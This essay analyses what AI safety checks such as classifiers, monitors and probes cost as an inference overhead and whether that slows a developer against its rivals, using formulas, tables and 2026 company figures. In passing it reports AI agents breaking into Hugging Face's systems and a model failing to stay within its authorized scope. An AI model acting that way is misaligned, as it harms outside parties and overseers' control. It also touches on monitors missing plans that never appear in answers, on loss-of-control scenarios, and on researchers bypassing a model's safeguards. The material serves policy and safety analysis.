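Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, tested whether tight budgets slow progress. It limited the cost of each task to a fraction of what a person would charge, from 1/4 down to 1/32, and measured the length of the tasks models could complete within the limit. That length still doubled about every three months. If an eightfold tighter budget barely changes the pace, an overhead of 24% is unlikely to change it either. The safeguarded model could still be slightly behind at any given date, as the constant delay implies.

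#### Open-weight models

The lag of open-weight models matters because they are often the only unconstrained models people can get, since anyone who downloads one can run it without external checks. According to the table, a closed model four months ahead would keep its advantage at equal cost with a safety overhead of up to 71%, even if prices fall only fivefold a year. People who can't rent a data center are further behind, since Epoch AI finds that the best models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by up to a year.

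However, the four-month lead compares the best scores regardless of price. Gundlach and colleagues found that in November 2025, open-weight models offered much of the best value on GPQA Diamond at low and medium prices, while closed models led mainly at the top. For an easy task, a closed model may have no lead to lose, and any overhead would put it further behind. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* adds that an advantage over competitors at the frontier may be brief, because something better and cheaper soon follows.

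### Whether the overhead stays a constant fraction

The counter-argument assumes that the overhead rate stays the same while models change. By the usual rule of two operations per parameter for each token, the rate for a single check is

*t* = (*M* × *m*) / (*N* × *n*)

where the check has *M* parameters and processes *m* tokens, and the answering model has *N* parameters and processes *n* tokens. All four can change over time.

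The percentage overhead of a safety check falls if the answering model grows and the check doesn't. An 8-billion-parameter classifier that adds 8% to the computation of a 100-billion-parameter model would add 0.8% to that of a trillion-parameter model. Frontier models have been getting larger, so this favours frontier developers.

Developers often use a smaller model to offer an old capability at a lower price, which raises the overhead rate of an unchanged check. For a model with 20 billion parameters, the same classifier adds 40%. Suppose a check added 0.3 cents, or 1%, when o3 answered a science question for 30 cents. If the check still cost 0.3 cents when the answer cost 0.04 cents, the overhead rate would be 750%. The price with the check included could never fall below 0.3 cents, however cheap the answer became.

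That example is extreme, because cheaper chips lower the cost of both the answer and the check. In the open-weight figures for GPQA Diamond, the cost of an answer falls 4.6-fold a year, while cheaper hardware alone would lower the cost of an unchanged check by a factor of about 1.4. An overhead rate of 1% would then rise to about 3% after a year and 10% after two. To prevent this, the developer has to make its checks more efficient as quickly as its models. Anthropic has done better than that so far, cutting its overhead from 23.7% to about 1% in roughly a year, though the two figures come from different models. A saving of that size would be hard to repeat, and with the rate already at 1%, repeating it would gain little.

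Some checks may need more computation as the model grows. If only an equally capable monitor can understand what a model is doing, the overhead rate stays near 100%, and the delay stays near 99 days even if prices fall 13-fold a year. Probes avoid this problem. In an ordinary language model, the number of parameters in a layer grows roughly with the square of the number of activations, while the number in a linear probe grows only in proportion to the activations. Doubling the activations in every layer therefore roughly halves the probe's share of the computation.

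#### Longer reasoning

Whether longer reasoning lowers the overhead rate depends on whether the check reads that reasoning. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters processes a request and answer totaling 1,000 tokens, plus 1,000 tokens of reasoning, and a check with 10 billion parameters reads everything. The overhead rate is 10%, and it stays at 10% if the reasoning grows to 10,000 tokens, because the model and the check both process the extra tokens. If the check reads only the request and answer, the same growth lowers the rate from 5% to about 0.9%.

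Having the monitor skip the model's reasoning therefore becomes more attractive as that reasoning gets longer, but the monitor could then miss a plan that never appears in the answer. A monitor that writes its own reasoning might also need to write more to assess a complicated plan. If the monitor's reasoning grows faster than the model's, the overhead rate rises.

#### More dangers to check for

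Stronger models may also need more checks, as Claude Fable 5 did when Anthropic extended its classifiers beyond weapons. If the number of checks doubles each year and the relative cost of each one halves, the overhead rate stays constant. If the cost falls more slowly, the rate rises, as Cotton-Barratt expects for a technology that hasn't yet reached its peak safety tax.

A moderate rise would not change the result much. If the overhead rose from 1% to 10% while prices fell 13-fold a year, the delay would grow from a day and a half to two weeks, still slightly less than the 16 days for which Gemini 2.5 Pro held its record. At that pace, the delay would reach four months only if a developer used more computation to check answers than to produce them.

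## Whether a developer that pays for safety falls behind its rivals

A small safety overhead is unlikely to lose a developer many customers at 2026 prices, because leading models already differ in price by far more than most checks add. An overhead does more damage when the developer has too few chips to meet demand, or when checks slow down the AI systems that help build its next model. Delaying a release can set a developer back more than checking every request. If prices fall fivefold a year, a 14-day delay is equivalent to an overhead of about 6%.

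### What a 10% tax does to the price

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike writes that a 10% performance tax "might be prohibitive" in a competitive market, because a developer that is 10% more expensive than its competitors could lose many customers in the long run. He considers the risk especially high for models sold through an API, where customers can switch easily.

Computation may be only a small part of the price, so 10% more computation need not raise the price by 10%, as the argument assumes. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), which analyzes the accounts Anthropic published before selling shares to the public, in the first half of 2026 the company kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to serve customers. If serving costs the other 15 cents, a 10% overhead adds 1.5 cents, which a 1.5%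 price increase would cover.

A year earlier, Anthropic kept 12 cents of each dollar of revenue. The same overhead would have added 8.8 cents to its 88 cents of serving costs, taking almost three-quarters of what it kept. Leike's warning therefore applies much more to a developer with thin margins than to one with wide margins. Anthropic warns that new hardware could arrive before the revenue to pay for it, so its margins may not stay wide.

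Whether the developer falls behind also depends on how strongly customers react to a higher price. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites estimates that the short-run price elasticity of demand for language-model tokens is just above one. Elasticity is roughly the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. At an elasticity of 1.1, a developer that charges 10% more sells about 10% fewer tokens and loses about 1% of its revenue. At an elasticity of 5, it sells 38% fewer tokens and loses about 32% of its revenue. Gan notes that customers may respond more strongly over time, which is what Leike had in mind.

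Price differences between leading models are much larger than 10%. On CursorBench 4.1, Claude Opus 5.5 costs about four times as much per task as Gemini 4 Neon for nearly the same score. A new version of a model can also change the cost by more than most safety checks do. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5. If the company had added checks with a 23.7% overhead at the same time, the cost would still have fallen by about 26%.

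These gaps make a safety check less likely to decide which model a customer buys. They don't show that customers ignore price, because some may be about to switch and others may prefer the expensive model for reasons that a coding test doesn't measure. If two models are otherwise nearly equal, a price difference of a few percent could still decide the sale.

### Revenue at a developer with strict safeguards

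Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. The company was already running classifiers on some of its models, so a developer can grow very fast while running checks that add a few percent to the cost of inference.

The first-half figures are a poor measure of how Claude Fable 5's much stricter safeguards affected revenue. Fable went on sale on June 9, and Anthropic had to suspend it three days later, so nearly all of that revenue came from other models. The third quarter is a better test. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi puts revenue for that quarter at $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second. Growth had slowed sharply, since revenue more than doubled between the first quarter and the second.

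According to thezvi, people disliked several of Anthropic's Opus models that year, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed them. But thezvi also mentions Fable's data retention, the safety measure that may exclude customers with strict confidentiality rules. Anthropic may have lost some revenue because of this measure, though nobody has separated its effect from those of the other factors.

Anthropic's fast growth does not rule out a loss from its safeguards, because it might have grown faster without them. Its main rivals run checks too, so customers who disliked checks had few leading models to switch to. Anthropic also had more demand than it could serve. If ten customers want capacity that is only enough for eight, and one of the eight leaves because of refusals, one of the other two takes that place and revenue stays the same.

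The loss might appear later, when Anthropic has more capacity to sell. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company has signed up for roughly $800 billion of additional computing. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* (2026) reports that about 80% of first-half revenue depended on usage, and that two customers reportedly provided about a fifth of the total. If either moved its work to a competitor, Anthropic's revenue could fall quickly.

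### When chips are scarce

A shortage of chips also makes each safety check more expensive. Anthropic says it has consistently operated in an environment where "customer demand exceeds available compute". It can buy extra capacity at short notice, but usually at a higher price. If it doesn't, the chips running safety checks can't be used to serve customers or train models.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving customers and earned $16.29 billion in revenue, or about $6.80 for each dollar spent. If it could have used the computation for safety checks to serve more customers at the same prices, each dollar spent on those checks cost it about $6.80 in lost revenue.

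Suppose checks with an overhead of 1% covered all of this traffic. They would use about $24 million of computation, which could bring in up to $163 million if it served customers instead, at $6.80 of revenue for each dollar of computation. With an overhead of 23.7%, the checks would use about $456 million of computation and displace about $3.1 billion of revenue at the same rate. The lost revenue could be lower in both cases, because the additional customers might not pay as much.

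Anthropic could also take the computation from research. Serving customers used at most 27% of its computing budget, while training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion. Taking $456 million from that work would reduce it by about 8%, and $24 million by 0.4%. Customers would notice nothing at first, but the next model might be released later.

### Taking compute from customers or from research

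Gan analyzes this choice for safety research, which needs the same chips as safety checks at inference. In Gan's model, a lab uses 50% of its compute for research that makes AI more capable, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. Over an 18-month "takeoff period", its AI advances from automating programming to outperforming top experts. If the lab continues at full speed, the probability that people permanently lose control of the AI is 75% in the main scenario and 25% in a milder one.

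A regulator can move more compute into safety research as long as customers lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, and no new capability arrives more than 12 months late.

On these assumptions, a lab can do much more safety research without delaying any capability if it takes the compute from customers. Customers' share of compute falls from 45% to about 35%, and safety research's share rises to about 15%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. Doing more of the safety research early reduces it to 51%, because early knowledge protects against more of the later danger. In the milder scenario, the probability falls from 25% to 14%. Slowing capability research as well lowers the probability by less than one more percentage point in the main scenario.

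Sometimes it is better to take the compute for safety from capability research than from customers. This gives safety researchers more time, but it also postpones the end of the takeoff period, when the lab can give customers the chips it no longer needs for capability research. If customers could use less than 63.5% of all compute at that point, they lose little by waiting, and slowing research causes the smaller loss. If they could use more, they lose more by waiting, and taking the compute from them at the start causes the smaller loss.

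The answer also depends on how the lab divides its compute now. If more than 64% goes to capability research, taking a little of it causes so little delay that the extra safety compute should come from research in any case. Gan concludes that this applies to Anthropic, because at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 did not go to serving paying customers. However, the 73% includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64%.

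The probabilities in the model come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan treats them as assumptions rather than estimates. The main scenario also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period. The most important simplification for competition is that the model contains only one lab. A rival appears only as the 12-month limit on delay and can't attract customers who receive worse service.

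Total compute also doubles every six months in the model, no matter how much the lab sells. In practice, a lab that gave its customers 22% less compute (35% instead of 45%) might earn less and so buy fewer chips the next year. It could then fall behind even though it had protected its research at first.

### When AI speeds up the research

A small loss of research speed could grow if each model helps build the next one. In thezvi's reading, using AI to improve AI is Anthropic's core business plan, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if this fails. If so, safety checks on the AI systems that do research could affect its competitive position more than checks on customers' requests.

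Suppose that two developers start with equally good models and the same fixed amount of compute, and that AI does all their research. Better models make research faster. One developer runs checks with an overhead rate of *t* on all of this work, which leaves 1/(1 + *t*) of its compute for the research itself. Assume, as Gan does, that research speed varies with the square root of compute, and that neither developer learns from the other. If the unconstrained developer takes a time *T* to reach some level of capability, the safeguarded one takes √(1 + *t*) times as long:

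lag = *T* × (√(1 + *t*) − 1)

The table shows the lag in days.

| Overhead rate | *T* = 6 months | *T* = 1 year | *T* = 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 23.7% | 20 | 41 | 82 |
| 100% | 76 | 151 | 302 |

When prices fall at a steady rate, an overhead causes a constant delay, but here both the delay and the gap in capability keep growing. If the unconstrained developer doubles its capability every six months, a rival with an overhead of 23.7% is about 7% behind after six months and 24% after two years.

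The real lag would probably be smaller than the simple formula gives. In Gan's model, compute keeps growing, so the slower developer does its later research with more chips. By Gan's equations, an overhead of 23.7% on research would delay the end of the 18-month takeoff period by about 1.2 months, compared with 2.0 months by the simple formula. Advances also spread between companies. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* lists products, hiring, conversations at parties and hacking as ways this happens.

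A safety measure can also slow research while using hardly any computation, for example by making people wait for approval to run an experiment. Redwood Research suggests measuring such slowdowns by "effective serial speed", which is how fast a developer progresses compared with how fast it would progress if it ignored the risks of its own AI. If safety measures slow all of its staff and computers by 20%, a year's progress takes 15 months. This three-month delay is much larger than any in the table's one-year column, except the one for checks that use as much compute as the research.

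### The public model and the developer's own

Safeguards on a public model don't have to slow the developer's research. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Claude Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable and was available only to a few trusted partners, for defensive cybersecurity. A developer can also let its own researchers use a version without the public classifiers. The best public model may then be less capable than the best model the developer can use, so comparing public products would overstate how far the safeguards set back its research.

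Some safeguards may even help the developer compete. At launch, Anthropic deliberately made Fable less useful for building frontier AI models. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* criticizes this as a way to protect Anthropic's market position in the name of safety. Whatever the motive, a restriction that applies only to outsiders denies rivals a research tool that the developer can still use. An outside AI researcher might find Fable less capable than a cheaper competitor, even as the restriction helps Anthropic stay ahead.

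This advantage disappears if the developer trains the restriction into weights it also uses internally, as it may have done with Fable 5.2. Internal AI systems need checks too, because they can have access to valuable code and many chips. The overhead on internal use could be higher or lower than on public traffic, and developers publish much less about it.

### Rules, customers and leads

If the law required every developer to run checks with the same overhead, nobody would gain an advantage by leaving them out. Suppose one model costs $1.00 per task and its rival costs $1.10. With a 10% overhead on both, they cost $1.10 and $1.21, and the first is still about 9% cheaper. In practice, the percentages would differ somewhat, since the same classifier adds a larger percentage to the cost of a smaller model. People who run open-weight models on their own computers might also ignore the rule.

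Anthropic wants rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. According to thezvi, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it, but it won't slow its development unless the rest of the industry does too. Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that some analysts and experts think no leading lab would slow down if this risked giving rivals an advantage.

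Customers may also be willing to pay for safety. If a 10% overhead adds 1.5 cents of cost per dollar of revenue, and careful customers will pay 2% more for a model with good checks, the higher price covers the added cost. Anthropic tells investors that it expects the market to reward safe and reliable systems, but also says that the returns on its safety investments are unclear.

A developer with a lead might choose to spend more on safety. Redwood Research argues that a more capable developer will give up more progress to reduce risk if each gain in capability is worth less to it than the one before. This effect is weaker than one might expect because the developer's advances spread to its competitors.

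This reasoning applies to developers who care about the risk themselves. A developer under pressure from regulators, employees or the public may instead choose whichever measures satisfy those groups. Those measures could be expensive without making the model much safer, so a developer that spends more on safety and falls further behind isn't necessarily safer.

### Delays and suspensions

The earlier formula for how much overhead a lead can absorb also converts a delay into an equivalent overhead.

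| Delay | Equivalent overhead, prices fall 5-fold a year | Equivalent overhead, prices fall 13-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 6% | 10% |
| 18 days | 8% | 13% |
| 30 days | 14% | 23% |
| 60 days | 30% | 52% |

In August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In this training, a model learns from rewards for good results to prepare it for release. If the pause delayed every planned release by 14 days, it was equivalent to an overhead of 6% to 10%. But OpenAI paused only part of its training, so some of its work may have stayed on schedule.

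The company also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal safety tests. Even a 30-day delay would equal an overhead of 14% to 23%, far above the 1% for Anthropic's newest published classifiers. Customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, so they lost only the improvement the newer model would have brought.

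#### Why Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for about 18 days because of a government order, not as a safety precaution of its own. On June 12, the US government imposed export controls on Fable and Mythos after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code that showed how to exploit one. The order required Anthropic to cut off access for foreign nationals, including those in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

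Anthropic says several weaker models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It still chose to add the stricter cybersecurity classifier described earlier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access to Fable returned the next day.

Mythos has fewer safeguards than Fable and was subject to the same order, so releasing Fable without safeguards would probably not have prevented the 18-day suspension. It would therefore be misleading to blame the suspension on having safeguards. It is better evidence that a weakness in the safeguards, or a dispute about one, can cost more than running them. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) describes the shutdown as commercially costly and reports critics' view that it gave Chinese open-source developers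 time to catch up. That month, OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

A suspension probably costs more than the equivalent overhead of 8% to 13% suggests. Customers can still use a model that has an overhead, at a somewhat higher cost, but during the suspension they had to move their work to a different model, and some may not have come back.

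#### Waiting before a release

Interconnects estimates that Fable reached the public more than two months after Anthropic finished training it. The estimate relies on the date of the original Mythos release, which Interconnects calls an imperfect measure. Anthropic used part of that time to work on safeguards, and in the month before the launch it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Any developer also needs time to test a model and prepare to serve it. But even if safety work accounted for only 30 of the 60 days, the wait was equivalent to an overhead of at least 14%.

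Spending more on checks could therefore help a developer keep up if it allows an earlier release. With prices falling fivefold a year, an overhead of 6% is worth accepting if it brings the release forward by more than two weeks. Better checks might also prevent some pauses. OpenAI paused in August after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If closer monitoring would have stopped the agents, it could have used several percent more computation and still set OpenAI back less than losing two weeks of training.
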